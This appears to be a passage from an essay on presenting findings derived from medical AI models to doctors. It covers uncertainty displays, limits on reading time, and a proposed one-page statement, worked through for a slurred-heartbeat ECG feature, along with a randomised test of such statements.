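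Doctors also need to know how uncertain a result is, but a number alone may not change their behaviour. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians trusted the model about equally whether it reported high or low confidence (6.95 and 6.96 on the trust scale). In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model that displayed its uncertainty. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining the source of the uncertainty lowered their confidence in wrong predictions that the model had marked as uncertain. The study was very small, and such explanations offer little protection when a model is wrong but reports low uncertainty.

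For a new finding, stating the source of the doubt in words is more useful. Doctors can use a note such as "tested at one hospital" or "not tested in people over 80" to see which patients to be careful with.

Doctors have limited time to read. The cardiovascular staff valued charts that gave a quick overview. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words per case, and the radiologists had no time limit, so the explanations might help less in a busy department. A written summary of a finding should be short enough to read between patients, with the full evidence available elsewhere.

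### A one-page statement

A one-page statement could cover most of these needs. The table gives a reason for each item and an example entry for the slurred heartbeat that researchers extracted from a model of sudden cardiac death.

| Item | Evidence that doctors need it | Entry for the slurred heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | *From Algorithm to Bedside* considers a tool unready if nobody can say what should change. | Nothing yet. No trial has used the slur to choose treatment. |
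| Definition | Metzger and colleagues warn that physicians may label the same feature differently. | Small average voltage change between the R peak and the end of the QRS complex in lead aVL. No agreed cut-off. |
| Agreement between readers | Two pathologists agreed on 90% of tumours, but chance alone would have produced much of that. | Not reported for cardiologists reading by eye. |
| Risk per 1,000 | An odds ratio of 1.3 can mean 6 extra cases per 1,000 or 45. | About 14 sudden deaths per 1,000 heart tracings within a year in the riskiest 1.8%, compared with 5 per 1,000 overall. |
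| Where it has held up | A rule based on three blood tests for COVID-19 failed in other countries. | Significant in Sweden and the United States. Similar but not significant in a smaller Taiwanese sample. |
| Other explanations | Most clinicians in the Michigan study did not know that models can be biased, so researchers must do this check. | Adjusted for heart rate, intervals and signal direction, but not for the height of the R wave. |
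| When it may mislead | Ghassemi argues that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. | Obesity and some lung diseases weaken the signal and could imitate the slur. The main results exclude people aged 80 or over. |

The statement should begin with the advice on what to do, since some readers will read no further. It should also include a date and name someone responsible for correcting it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* asks who is accountable when a tool fails, and the same question applies to a finding that later proves false.

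Most entries for the slur are short because there is little evidence, and a doctor can see this at a glance. A press release about the same finding could easily leave out the first, third and last rows.

Researchers could test one-page statements in a randomised experiment by giving them to half the doctors and giving the other half the abstracts of the original papers. Some of the findings would be well supported, and others would be known shortcuts, such as the letters that made COVID-19 X-rays easy to recognise. The researchers would count separately how often each group accepted the sound findings and how often it rejected the shortcuts.
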